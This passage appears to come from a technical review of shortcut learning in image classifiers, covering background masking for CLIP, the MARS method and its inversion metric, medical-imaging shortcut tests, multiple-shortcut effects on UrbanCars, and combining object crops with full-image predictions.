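Training methods raise the same issue. *Explanation-guided learning* aims to make a model's explanations point to the object instead of the shortcut. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tests whether such training also changes the model's behaviour, using images in which the object and the shortcut are controlled separately. With a ResNet-18, the most reliable single method augmented the training images, while other training objectives had less systematic effects. Reliance on the shortcut was easiest to reduce when the shortcut could be isolated from the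 object.

Wang and Lu also tested the reverse case, in which a probe can no longer read the cue. The concept-erasure method LEACE changes the features so that no linear classifier can recover a chosen attribute from them. Applied at the cue's location, it reduced a probe's accuracy at recognising the cue from 92.4% to 50.9%, where chance is 50%. The residual was still 0.28 and worst-group accuracy was 82.6%, compared with 0.16 and 85.6% for Evidence Reset. These figures are averages over both datasets and architectures.

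Wang and Lu conclude that a prediction can still depend on a cue that a linear probe can't detect. This may be true in the middle of a network, where later layers can use information in nonlinear ways. But they applied their probe to the features just before the head, which is also linear. If no linear classifier can tell water from land using these features, the head's scores can't systematically separate the two either. The residual more likely comes from differences between individual images, or from useful information that the erasure damaged.

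## When does removing the background help CLIP, and when does it hurt?

Removing the background raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 50.8% to 67.3% but lowered it on ImageNet-9 from 87.5% to 26.3%. Both results come from Zawish and Davy, who tested the procedure on eight datasets. Accuracy rose on two, fell on five and stayed at zero on one. They also propose a metric meant to predict without labels whether removing the background will help or hurt. However, the metric's sign seems to follow from a choice the researchers make for each dataset.

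### How a background enters CLIP's score

CLIP chooses the label whose prompt vector $t_c$ is most similar to the image's vector. Its pretraining on captioned web images moves each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The prompt vectors serve as the weights of a linear head, but they are not fitted to the task's images. CLIP therefore lacks the correction that Aniraj and colleagues get by refitting their heads, and any errors caused by a black background remain.

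Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, split the score for a label into contributions from the object $o$, the scene $z$ and their combination. Leaving out a small remainder,

$$S_c = \langle e(o), t_c\rangle + \langle e(z), t_c\rangle + \langle r(o,z), t_c\rangle.$$

They argue that training strengthens the last two terms for objects and scenes that often appear together. They measure this co-occurrence with pointwise mutual information, $\log \frac{p(o,z)}{p(o)\,p(z)}$. If water appears in 60% of waterbird pictures but only 20% of all pictures, the ratio inside the logarithm is 3.

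Suppose a waterbird stands in a forest. The bird adds 0.03 more to the "waterbird" score than to the "landbird" score, while the forest adds 0.05 more to "landbird". CLIP answers "landbird" by a margin of 0.02, and deleting the forest corrects it. For a waterbird at sea, deleting the background removes evidence for the right answer, along with any benefit from the familiar pairing of waterbird and sea. So masking can correct an error only if the background favours the wrong label more strongly than the object favours the right one. Masking can also hurt when the fill affects CLIP's scores or the mask covers the object.

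### Eight datasets

Zawish and Davy call their procedure MARS. Their main model, an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, divides each image into 256 patches and processes the complete image once. MARS then reduces the resulting patch vectors to three dimensions with principal component analysis, smooths them across the grid and groups them into three clusters with k-means. The clustering needs no outlines or other annotations.

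MARS combines pixel masking with token dropping. Its software treats one cluster as the object and sets every pixel outside it to zero. CLIP then processes the edited image using only the half of its patch tokens that best fit the object cluster.

The table compares worst-group accuracy under MARS and under FastV, an ordinary pruning method that keeps the tokens with the most attention at an intermediate layer. Like MARS, FastV keeps half the tokens, but it isn't designed to find the object.

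| Dataset | Full image | MARS | FastV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.8% | 67.3% | 59.3% |
| UrbanCars | 22.8% | 40.3% | 26.2% |
| CelebA | 79.6% | 64.7% | 75.6% |
| MetaShift | 86.7% | 52.2% | 87.8% |
| ImageNet-9 | 87.5% | 26.3% | 85.3% |
| Oxford Pets | 52.6% | 0.0% | 52.6% |
| Caltech101 | 22.2% | 0.0% | 22.2% |
| ImageNet-D | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 50.3% | 31.4% | 51.1% |

The groups differ between datasets. In ImageNet-9, one group has original backgrounds and the other has backgrounds from random classes. In the last three datasets, each class is a group, so a score of zero means CLIP got every image of at least one class wrong.

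On UrbanCars, masking mostly spread CLIP's errors more evenly across the groups, so the gain is less impressive than it looks. Average accuracy rose only from 51.2% to 54.6% on a task with two labels, which means CLIP could barely tell urban cars from country ones with or without the background. On Waterbirds, the classifier did improve overall, with average accuracy rising from 77.8% to 80.3%.

The largest losses suggest that the masks often removed the objects themselves, since missing context alone can hardly explain them. The results imply that average accuracy over the five datasets from MetaShift down fell from about 85% to 35%. Yet when Wu and Cai used a detector to find the bird and masked everything else, CLIP's average accuracy on Waterbirds rose. Aniraj and colleagues' iFAM, a trained model that classifies from object patches alone, reached 97.5% on the original ImageNet-9 photographs.

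### Black pixels and missing tokens

Zawish and Davy also tested the two parts of MARS separately on three datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets, over three random seeds.

| Input to CLIP | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 50.8% (77.8%) | 22.8% (51.2%) | 79.6% (87.3%) |
| Black background, all tokens | 66.5% (81.0%) | 39.3% (52.6%) | 65.2% (75.6%) |
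| Original pixels, object half of tokens | 66.3% (80.1%) | 29.0% (52.7%) | 74.9% (85.3%) |
| Both edits (MARS) | 67.3% (80.3%) | 40.3% (54.6%) | 64.7% (74.0%) |
| FastV | 59.3% (79.4%) | 26.2% (53.1%) | 75.6% (85.6%) |
| Half of tokens most similar to text | 18.5% (56.5%) | 20.0% (49.0%) | 74.0% (84.9%) |

On Waterbirds, blackening the background or dropping tokens alone gives nearly the whole gain of doing both, and the three versions differ by well under the standard deviation of about 3 points. FastV, which doesn't locate the bird, achieves about half of that gain. On UrbanCars, blackening the background adds 16.5 points, while dropping tokens adds only 6.2.

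The UrbanCars difference may arise partly because the pruning keeps exactly 128 tokens, whatever the size of the object. If a car fills 30% of the picture, it occupies about 77 patches, and the other 51 retained tokens show scenery. MARS blacks out those 51 patches.

The CelebA loss comes mainly from the pixel mask. Blackening the background lowers worst-group accuracy by 14.4 points, and pruning lowers it by 4.7. Adding pruning to blackening lowers it by only another half point. This comparison doesn't isolate missingness bias, because the two edits remove different amounts of the image. A cleaner test would blacken a set of patches in one run and drop the same patches in another.

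On CelebA, the choice of fill determined whether masking helped or hurt. In a separate run, black fill lowered worst-group accuracy by 17.0% relative to the full-image score, while what Zawish and Davy call greyscale fill raised it by 5.9%. On ImageNet-9, switching from black to greyscale fill only reduced the loss from 63.2% to 50.4%.

The paper doesn't define greyscale fill but lists mean fill as a separate option, so greyscale fill probably removes the region's colours and leaves its shapes visible. If so, the improvement could come from restored content as well as from a less disruptive fill. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, black, mean and blurred fills performed about equally well, and greyscale was the exception, which would make sense if it left the scenery recognisable.

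Zawish and Davy describe the foreground they keep in CelebA images as the face, so the mask may also remove the hair that CLIP has to classify. When Wu and Cai kept the hair region instead, worst-group accuracy rose.

Small changes to the clustering also affect the results. Using five clusters instead of three raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 38.4% to 45.6% in a single run. A faster version of the segmentation produced masks that overlapped the originals by only 60% to 68%. Worst-group accuracy still stayed the same or rose slightly on all three datasets tested, so high accuracy under MARS is not evidence that the masks outline objects precisely.

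MARS was also slow, at 55.2 milliseconds per image, compared with 15.7 for ordinary CLIP and 12.4 for FastV. With the faster segmentation, it took 27.5 milliseconds per image when processing 128 images together. Most of the remaining time is spent running CLIP twice.

### Spurious inversion

One way to find the object is to keep the image patches that best match its name. Keeping the half of the tokens most similar to the text lowered worst-group accuracy on seven of the eight datasets, including a drop from 50.8% to 18.5% on Waterbirds. On the eighth, ImageNet-D, worst-group accuracy was already zero.

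Zawish and Davy attribute this to "spurious inversion". They find that, on datasets with a background shortcut, background patches are more similar to the prompt "a photo of a bird" than the bird's own patches are. They reason that birds vary greatly in appearance while the scenery around them is more consistent, so contrastive training would align the scenery more reliably with the text.

Earlier work found the same pattern on ordinary photographs. *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) reported that CLIP's patch features match class names better in the background than in the foreground, in both transformers and convolutional networks. Li, Wang and colleagues measured the effect in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023), using human-annotated object outlines. They rescaled each image's patch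 similarities to run from 0 to 1, then subtracted the background's mean similarity from the object's.

The result was negative in all 20 combinations of five CLIP models and four datasets, ranging from −10 to −28 percentage points. None of the datasets was built around a background shortcut, though they contain natural pairings, such as boats and water, so co-occurrence may still contribute. But inversion seems much more common than the problem it is supposed to diagnose.

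Li, Wang and colleagues trace it to the way patches exchange information. CLIP's training matches the text to a summary of the whole image, so nothing forces an individual patch's vector to match the text for what the patch shows. In the last attention step, a patch may collect most of its information from unrelated regions. Their remedy replaces the usual query-key comparison with a comparison of value vectors:

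$$\operatorname{softmax}(s\,QK^\top)V \quad\longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{softmax}(s\,VV^\top)V.$$

Here $s$ is a scaling factor. Each patch now draws mainly on patches with similar content. For a ViT-B/16 on one dataset, changing only the last layer, without any training, raised the object-minus-background score from −16.7 to +29.1. The background's high similarity therefore depends strongly on how the last layer mixes the patches, and isn't a direct measure of what the background contributes to the prediction.

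The prompt is also too general to reveal a shortcut. A forest can resemble "a photo of a bird" without being closer to "landbird" than to "waterbird", and only a difference between the two labels can change CLIP's answer. Wu and Cai made a more relevant comparison. They measured whether a background alone was closer to one label's prompt than to the other's, and found that the closer label tended to be the one CLIP chose for the full image.

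### The metric and its rule

The Spurious Inversion Metric (SIM) is the average difference in text similarity between background and foreground:

$$\text{SIM}(D) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\big(\bar{s}_{\text{bg}}(g) - \bar{s}_{\text{fg}}(g)\big).$$

Here $G$ is the number of groups in dataset $D$, and the two terms are the mean similarities of background and foreground patches in group $g$. If background patches average 0.24 and foreground patches 0.20, the metric is +0.04. The rule is to use MARS when the metric is positive and FastV otherwise.

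The following table shows the metric for the main model and the effect of MARS on worst-group accuracy, relative to the full image.

| Dataset | SIM | Relative change under MARS | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | +0.044 | +25.6% | Correct |
| UrbanCars | +0.051 | +82.5% | Correct |
| MetaShift | +0.025 | −39.7% | Wrong |
| CelebA | −0.019 | −19.6% | Correct |
| ImageNet-9 | −0.021 | −70.0% | Correct |
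| Oxford Pets | −0.024 | −100.0% | Correct |
| Caltech101 | −0.019 | −100.0% | Correct |
| ImageNet-D | −0.016 | 0% before and after | Counted as correct |

Seven correct predictions out of eight give a one-sided $p$-value of $9/256 = 0.035$ against coin tossing. Without the tie on ImageNet-D, six out of seven are correct and $p = 8/128 = 0.063$. Zawish and Davy report both figures and acknowledge how much depends on the tie.

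Coin tossing is a weak baseline, though. Always predicting harm would be right on six of the eight datasets, counting the tie the same way. The metric is right on only one more, because it gets Waterbirds and UrbanCars right but MetaShift wrong.

The deployment policy of following the metric gives a mean worst-group accuracy of 49.4%, slightly lower than always using FastV (51.1%) or leaving CLIP alone (50.3%). All three are much higher than always using MARS, which averages 31.4%. Compared with FastV, the policy gains 8 points on Waterbirds and 14 on UrbanCars but loses 36 on MetaShift.

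### Does the definition fix the sign in advance?

To compute the metric, Zawish and Davy use text similarity to decide which cluster is the object. When they expect the shortcut to be in the background, they choose the cluster less similar to the prompt. For datasets such as CelebA, where the shortcut is in the foreground, they choose the more similar cluster.

Suppose an image has three clusters of equal size, with similarities of 0.18, 0.21 and 0.24. Under the first rule, the object is the cluster at 0.18 and the background averages 0.225, so the difference is +0.045. Under the reversed rule, the object is the cluster at 0.24 and the background averages 0.195, so the difference is −0.045. The sign changes only because the researchers' expectation about the shortcut changed, since the image and the model are the same in both cases.

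As described, the procedure practically guarantees a positive metric for datasets classed as having a background shortcut and a negative one for the rest. The guarantee isn't complete because the software picks the cluster by the similarity of its mean vector, while the metric averages the similarities of individual patches. The two can occasionally rank clusters differently, but this is unlikely to change the sign of the average over a whole dataset.

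The published values fit this interpretation. Zawish and Davy computed the metric for six CLIP models on all eight datasets, and its sign for each dataset was the same in every model. UrbanCars was always positive, though its value was only +0.0011 in one model. The metric was positive for three datasets, the same three on which they expected masking to help.

They give CelebA as an example of the reversed rule but don't say which rule they used for ImageNet-9, Oxford Pets, Caltech101 and ImageNet-D. The negative values imply that they used the reversed rule there too, unless the code differs from the description.

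Their check without group labels used 200 images from each dataset, drawn without regard to group, and gave the same eight signs. This doesn't resolve the problem, because a sign that depends on the definition would also stay the same when only the sample changes.

The seven correct predictions are therefore best credited to how the researchers sorted the datasets. That sorting is useful because one should check whether the shortcut is in the background before masking it. But it requires knowing what the shortcut is, which the metric was supposed to make unnecessary.

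The reversed rule may also have caused some of the losses it appeared to predict. It keeps the cluster that best matches the text, and Li, Wang and colleagues found that background patches usually match the text better. On ImageNet-9 and Oxford Pets, MARS may often have kept the background and blacked out the object. This would explain why accuracy fell sharply on these datasets, and why pruning by text similarity also hurt. Keeping a different cluster, or using outlines from an independent segmentation model, would test this explanation.

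It can't explain the result on MetaShift, where the metric is positive and the software must have kept the cluster with the lower similarity. Zawish and Davy suggest that MetaShift's 11 scene contexts are too varied for any one of them to outrank the animal. A simpler reason for the lack of benefit is that CLIP already scored 86.7% on the worst group, which left little to correct. Neither reason explains the 34-point loss. Poor masks probably contributed here too, since iFAM reached 88.6% on the same group while classifying only the patches it had learned to keep.

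### Does the size of the metric help?

The definition determines the sign of the value but not its magnitude, so a larger positive value could still indicate a larger benefit. On the main model, the three datasets with positive values follow this pattern. MetaShift has the lowest value and loses accuracy, Waterbirds comes next, and UrbanCars has the highest value and the largest relative gain. The rank correlation over the seven datasets with a defined change is 0.78, though much of that comes from the difference between the datasets with positive values and those with negative values.

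This order doesn't hold in the other models. In the three smaller ones, MetaShift has a higher value than UrbanCars, yet MARS did worse than FastV on MetaShift and better on UrbanCars. The largest value in the whole experiment, +0.085, is for Waterbirds with ViT-H/14, where MARS scored 12% on the worst group and FastV 45%.

The rule chose the better method in 31 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset ($p = 0.030$). Unlike the first test, this one compares MARS with FastV instead of with the full image, and it counts the eight ties as wrong. Under the same scoring, always choosing FastV would have been right 27 times. The $p$-value is calculated as if the 48 results were independent, but each dataset appears six times, and Zawish and Davy note that the effective sample size is closer to eight.

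The individual comparisons are noisy as well. With MARS, the main model scored 52.2% on MetaShift in the first experiment and 71% in this one. On Waterbirds, MARS's lead over FastV with that model shrank from 8 points to 1. Even so, MARS beat FastV on UrbanCars in all six models and on Waterbirds in five, while FastV won on CelebA, MetaShift and ImageNet-9 in all six. So the pattern of gains and losses under this procedure is fairly consistent across models, though the metric doesn't explain it.

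### ERICT: masking what the class token attends to

*ERICT* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the pixels unchanged and changes which patches the class token can draw on. It first uses auxiliary prompts to identify "concept tokens", which should capture features that stay the same when the surroundings change. This gives a mask over the patch tokens, which the method applies to the class token's attention weights inside the image encoder. The method needs no labelled data, no fine-tuning and no language model to write elaborate prompts.

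In the simplest version of such an edit, the class token gives masked patches no attention weight and the softmax rescales the weights on the other patches, as with an ordinary attention mask. The edit adds no filler to the image, so no black region can influence CLIP's prediction.

However, this edit restricts only the class token. Bird patches can still attend to the forest and pass information about it to the class token, so the edit blocks less than early masking does. It does affect the class token, though, unlike the late masks that failed on Aniraj and colleagues' frozen transformer.

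Dong and colleagues report significant improvements in both overall and worst-group accuracy, and the best results to date among comparable methods. The gains show that prompts can help locate useful tokens even though simple text-guided pruning failed, so it evidently matters how the method uses the similarities.

Peng and colleagues also use text to separate object from background, but they compare the text with each patch's contribution to the class token through attention, rather than with the patch's final vector. The image's vector, which CLIP is trained to align with text, is approximately the sum of these contributions. A check on ImageNet supports this approximation: replacing the attention outputs with their averages reduced accuracy to below 0.1%, while doing the same to the other components reduced it by only about 1%.

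They turn each contribution $v_j$ into a background weight,

$$w_z(j) = 1 - \max_c \sigma\big(S(v_j, t_c)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps the score to a value between 0 and 1. A patch that matches none of the labels gets a high weight. The weighted average of all contributions gives an estimate $C(z)$ of the vector that the background would produce alone.

The method then subtracts the background's prediction from the full image's prediction:

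$$p(c \mid x) - p(c \mid C(z)).$$

Suppose CLIP gives "landbird" a probability of 0.6 and "waterbird" 0.4 for a waterbird in a forest. If the estimated background alone gives 0.8 and 0.2, subtracting these leaves −0.2 for "landbird" and +0.2 for "waterbird", so the corrected answer is "waterbird". The method also combines the estimated object vector with vectors for other scenes, to favour predictions that hold across different surroundings.

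Peng and colleagues report substantial gains in worst-group and average accuracy on context-sensitive benchmarks. Their method combines several corrections, so the gains can't all be credited to its choice of tokens. Subtraction has an advantage over deletion here because the full image still supplies any useful interaction between object and scene. Combining an object crop with the full image also keeps that context.

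## What if the shortcut lies inside the object, or the background is needed?

Masking at inference assumes that the shortcut has its own region, that removing this region leaves no other shortcut, and that the classifier needs nothing in it. The first assumption fails on CelebA portraits, where gender is visible almost everywhere. The second fails on UrbanCars, which pairs a misleading background with a misleading object. The third fails on images of mushrooms, because a mushroom's surroundings are real evidence of its species.

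*A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) adds a local and a diffuse shortcut to small photographs from CIFAR-10. The local shortcut is a line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other, and deleting a single patch would remove it. The diffuse shortcut is a faint pattern of Gaussian noise over the whole image, with a different pattern for each class. Deleting patches would remove this noise only if the whole image were deleted, because every patch contains some of it.

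A patient's age is an example of a diffuse shortcut. Kuhn and colleagues cite a review of hundreds of models for diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays, which found that shortcuts based on age had often inflated the reported accuracy. Age affects the bones, heart and lungs, so no mask can hide it without also hiding signs of the disease.

### Collars and neckties in CelebA

When Kuhn and colleagues applied their patch search to CelebA, it found shirt collars, jewellery and neckties rather than gender itself. They used the dataset's 40 labelled attributes to confirm that such cues were spurious correlations. A language model's summary of the patches also listed beards and blond hair as possible shortcuts. Blond hair is the core feature in the usual CelebA task, so dropping those patches would remove what the classifier has to recognise.

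A necktie reveals gender, so masking it removes part of the shortcut, but a model can still infer gender from the rest of the portrait. Suppose five parts of a portrait each independently indicate gender correctly 80% of the time. A majority vote of all five is right 94% of the time, and masking two lowers this only to 90%.

Kuhn and colleagues conclude that removing one shortcut in CelebA leads the model to rely on another. But they do not report accuracy after masking, and their transformer already exceeded 90% accuracy on the worst group without it, so there was little room for improvement. The ordinary network in the MaskTune experiments did far worse on that group and would have been a more useful test. Masking the background instead would not solve the problem, because the face stays visible, and it lowered CLIP's accuracy.

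### Covering the lesion or the lungs

Medical researchers have tested for shortcuts by hiding the region a doctor would examine. Bissoto and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, trained classifiers on skin photographs with less and less information about the lesion. One version blacks out the lesion but leaves its outline. The next covers it with a rectangle, which hides the outline. The last enlarges the rectangle to cover at least 70% of the image, making the lesion's size hard to tell too.

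With the largest rectangle, the area under the ROC curve was still above 0.7, compared with 0.88 for full images and 0.5 for guessing. The classifier also beat an accuracy benchmark based on dermatologists' performance. When Bissoto and colleagues gave their models extra clinical information instead, the results didn't improve.

The visible border can contain surgical ink, rulers and coloured patches. *Skin Deep Unlearning* describes an experiment that compared the same 130 lesions with and without surgical markings. The markings made a classifier much worse at recognising benign lesions. A follow-up by Bissoto's group, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), analysed seven such artefacts and concluded that the debiasing methods of the time weren't ready to solve the problem.

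However, the classifiers in the 2019 experiment were trained on covered images. Their accuracy shows that the border contains information about the diagnosis, but a classifier trained on full images might use the lesion instead. Some of the information in the border may also be medically relevant rather than an accident of data collection, because the skin around a lesion can show age and sun damage, which both affect cancer risk. *Skin Deep Unlearning* notes that researchers have proposed cutting away the surrounding skin to remove artefacts, but few do so because networks may use information there.

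Maguolo and Nanni, in *A Critic Evaluation Of Covid-19 Automatic Detection From X-Ray Images*, ran the same kind of test on chest X-rays. They blackened the centre of each scan, which removed most of the lungs, and trained classifiers on what was left. The results were similar to those with full scans. They conclude that several published testing protocols are unfair because the networks learn patterns in the dataset that are unrelated to COVID-19.

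Masking everything except the lungs would remove the edges of the scan, but perhaps not the shortcut. If the positive and negative scans come from different machines, differences in contrast or noise will be present inside the lungs too. A high score with the lungs covered proves that the area outside them is informative, but doesn't rule out shortcuts inside them.

In *A case for reframing automated medical image classification as segmentation*, Hooper, Chen and colleagues (2023) change the training labels instead of the images. Their network marks the pixels that show the disease, and software calls the scan positive if enough pixels are marked. Chest drains often accompany a collapsed lung, so a drain predicts "positive" when each image has a single label. When each pixel has its own label, the drain predicts the labels less well because its own pixels are labelled "negative".

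This improved performance by up to 44.8% on data where the spurious correlation no longer held. The argument applies only to spurious features that don't overlap the disease. Even then, the network can still use the drain when it labels the lung beside it, so the training weakens the shortcut but doesn't block it as early masking would.

### Removing one of two shortcuts

Images often contain several separate shortcuts, and reducing a model's reliance on one can increase its reliance on another. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to measure this. They compared accuracy on ordinary images, weighted as in the training set, with accuracy on images where the background, the object beside the car, or both contradict the label. The table shows the drop in percentage points. They gave GroupDRO and DFR labels for either both shortcuts or only one.

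| Training method and shortcut labels | Background contradicts | Object contradicts | Both contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO, both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| GroupDRO, background only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| DFR, both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| DFR, background only | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| DFR, object only | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

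With background labels only, GroupDRO nearly stops relying on the background but relies more than twice as much on the object. With object labels only, the reverse happens. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole. It probably happens because each cue matches the label in 95% of training images, so once training stops rewarding one cue, using the other is still an easy way to lower the loss.

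Li and colleagues tested on 500 images, and in only about 125 of them does the background alone contradict the label. A change of one or two points is therefore within the noise, but GroupDRO's changes are far too large to be noise. Correcting one shortcut still helped on the hardest images, where both cues contradict the label. Ordinary training gets about 29% of these right, while GroupDRO gets 40% with background labels alone and 41% with object labels alone. Accuracy fell on images where only the uncorrected cue was misleading.

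All of these methods change the classifier's weights. Masking at inference doesn't, so it can't increase the weight on the remaining cue, but it can still create new errors. Suppose a classifier computes

$$z = c + 1.5\,b + 1.2\,o,$$

where $c$, $b$ and $o$ stand for car, background and object, each +1 if urban and −1 if rural. An urban car in a city street beside a cow scores $1 + 1.5 - 1.2 = 1.3$, which is correct. Masking the street sets $b = 0$ and leaves −0.2, which is wrong, because the street had been cancelling out the cow. If the car stands in a field beside a cow, masking the field raises the score from −1.7 to −0.2, an improvement that doesn't change the answer. Masking both cues gives 1 in either case. Wang and Lu's results on UrbanCars fit this picture, since resetting both cues helped more than resetting either one alone.

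Methods that infer the shortcut labels are sensitive to when they infer them. Just Train Twice, for example, depends on which images its first model gets wrong. After one pass through the UrbanCars training set, an ordinary network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. Its errors therefore mostly identified images with unusual backgrounds, and the final model had a smaller drop for backgrounds (8.1 points) but a slightly larger one for objects (13.3). After two passes, the answers matched each cue just over 71% of the time, and the final model's drop was 23.3 points for backgrounds and 5.3 for objects.

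Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several heads on the same features, each using images with one kind of edit, such as swapped backgrounds. Another small classifier sets each head's weight for a new image. This cut the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method needs no shortcut labels for individual images, but someone has to know which kinds of shortcut to edit.

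Their evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Adding a Chinese watermark to photographs raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons by 30 points, because many cartons in the training set carry one. Training the last layer with swapped backgrounds slightly reduced reliance on backgrounds but increased the watermark's effect to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so that six-point increase is three images.

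Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, trained networks on versions of ImageNet-9 with the objects alone, with backgrounds, with watermarks, or with both, and tested them on images with random backgrounds and watermarks. Networks trained on objects alone did best overall, and those trained with backgrounds did worst. Training with both backgrounds and watermarks gave results in between, so the watermark seems to have reduced reliance on the background. Masking the weaker cue may therefore leave the classifier relying on the more harmful one, so anyone who removes a watermark should check the background again afterwards.

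### Classifying the object and the full image separately

Even a perfect mask can reduce accuracy if the background helps identify the object. In *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024) keep the background available without letting it affect how the model processes the object. They crop the image to the box a detector draws around the object, then label the crop with one classifier and the full image with another. If the detector finds nothing, they use the full image's label.

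The simplest way to combine the two is to take the more confident answer:

$$\hat y = \begin{cases} \hat y_{\text{crop}} & \text{if } p_{\text{crop}} \geq p_{\text{full}} \\ \hat y_{\text{full}} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the probability that each classifier gives its own top label. In one example, CLIP sees a "plug" in the crop with 46% confidence and a "car" in the full image with 80%, so the answer is "car", which is correct. In another, it sees an "apple" in the crop with 99% confidence and a "tennis ball" in the full image with 89%, and the crop wins, again correctly. A more cautious rule accepts the crop's label whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold, and compares the two only when it doesn't.

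The next table gives accuracy (%) for ConvNeXt classifiers, one trained on crops and another on full images. Hard ImageNet has 15 classes whose objects usually appear in the same settings. Spawrious contains generated pictures of four dog breeds, each with its own background in training and a different one in the test set. FungiTastic has photographs of more than 200 species of fungi.

| Test images | True label in detector's prompt | Full image | Crop | More confident | Crop preferred |
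|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ImageNet | Yes | 97.3 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 98.1 |
| Hard ImageNet, plain backgrounds | Yes | 90.5 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 89.9 |
| Hard ImageNet, unusual backgrounds | Yes | 81.3 | 85.9 | 89.1 | 87.2 |
| ImageNet | Yes | 82.4 | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.4 |
| ImageNet, clean labels | Yes | 92.0 | 92.0 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Stanford Dogs | No | 90.3 | 91.3 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| Spawrious | No | 43.2 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 91.3 |
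| FungiTastic | No | 43.2 | 43.1 | 45.2 | 44.7 |

The second column matters because the ImageNet crops use information that nobody has about a new image. For dogs and fungi, a general prompt such as "mushroom" is enough to find the object. ImageNet photographs often show several objects, so Janouskova and colleagues gave the detector the correct label. The classifier never receives that label, but the crop indicates which object to name. Cropping gains 3.2 points on ImageNet and nothing on the images whose labels earlier studies agree on, so much of the gain probably comes from photographs where it is unclear which object the label refers to.

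Results on Spawrious show the risk of bringing the background back. Cropping more than doubles accuracy, but choosing the more confident of the cropped and full-image predictions loses 15 points of that gain, because the full-image classifier is often confidently wrong. Choosing the combination rule on validation images lowered accuracy further, to 43.0%. The validation backgrounds matched the training ones, so validation accuracy couldn't show that the crop was needed.

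Combining any two classifiers tends to help. Janouskova and colleagues checked this by pairing classifiers that differed only in their random seed, again choosing the rule on validation images. On the fungi, separating object and context added nothing, as two full-image classifiers reached 48.5% and a crop classifier paired with a full-image one reached 48.3%. Separation did help on Hard ImageNet's unusual backgrounds, where the mixed pair reached 88.8%, compared with 82.9% for two full-image classifiers and 86.6% for two crop classifiers.

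The strongest evidence that context helps comes from information outside the picture. FungiTastic records each specimen's habitat, the material it grew on and the month. Adjusting the crop classifier's scores by how often each species occurs in each habitat raised accuracy from 44.0% to 48.2%. The month and the material each added about 1.8 points. A habitat record contains no stray objects or camera artefacts, so the habitat gain must come from where fungi grow, or at least from where people in this collection photographed them.

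### Models nobody retrained

Janouskova and colleagues also tested the method on unmodified vision-language models. They used BioCLIP, which specialises in living things, for fungi, and SigLIP2, a successor to CLIP-style models, for everything else. In each case, the same model labelled both the crop and the full image.

| Test images | True label in detector's prompt | Full image | Crop | More confident |
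|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ImageNet | Yes | 95.3 | 92.8 | 96.4 |
| Hard ImageNet, plain backgrounds | Yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Hard ImageNet, unusual backgrounds | Yes | 96.2 | 94.6 | 98.2 |
| Stanford Dogs | No | 84.1 | 84.5 | 85.1 |
| Spawrious | No | 95.3 | 96.7 | 96.4 |
| CounterAnimal, common backgrounds | No | 95.5 | 94.2 | 95.7 |
| CounterAnimal, rare backgrounds | No | 89.4 | 88.4 | 88.2 |
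| FungiTastic (BioCLIP) | No | 18.6 | 16.9 | 37.8 |

For SigLIP2, cropping alone lowers the average over the first seven rows from 93.7% to 93.0%, and the combination raises it to 94.3%. Both changes are small, and SigLIP2 already loses little on Spawrious because it never trained on that dataset's pairings of breed and background.

The rule can't have produced the paper's most striking result, BioCLIP's rise from 19% to 38%. The combined answer is always one of the two original answers, so it can be right only when at least one of them is. Even if the crop and the full image were never right about the same photograph, the combined accuracy could reach only $18.6 + 16.9 = 35.5\%$. The 33.5% reported for pairing the crop with a background-only image is also too high, since the two score 16.9% and 2.2% separately. Perhaps the combined scores used a different average over species.

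A later paper by the same group, *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025), supports this doubt. BioCLIP scores 18.6% on full images, 13.6% on crops and 18.8% with both, so adding crops to full images gains only 0.2 points, compared with the earlier doubling.

### Finding the object without its label

The 2025 paper also removes the need for the true label. Its detector proposes boxes around anything that looks like an object and gives each box $k$ a score $w_k$ for how object-like it is. The classifier labels every crop with some confidence $p_k$, and the software keeps the crop with the highest $w_k p_k$. It uses that crop's label if

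$$w_k p_k > w_1 p_{\text{full}},$$

where $w_1$ is the highest box score in the image, and the full image's label otherwise. Suppose two boxes have scores of 0.6 and 0.3, and the classifier's confidences are 0.7 and 0.9. The products are 0.42 and 0.27, so the software keeps the first crop. If the confidence for the full image is 0.8, its product is 0.48 and the full image wins.

The table gives accuracy (%) for an ordinary ImageNet classifier and for SigLIP2, neither retrained on crops. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them, and ObjectNet shows everyday objects at unusual angles and in unusual places.

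| Test images | ConvNeXt, full | Crop | Both | SigLIP2, full | Crop | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.4 | 82.1 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
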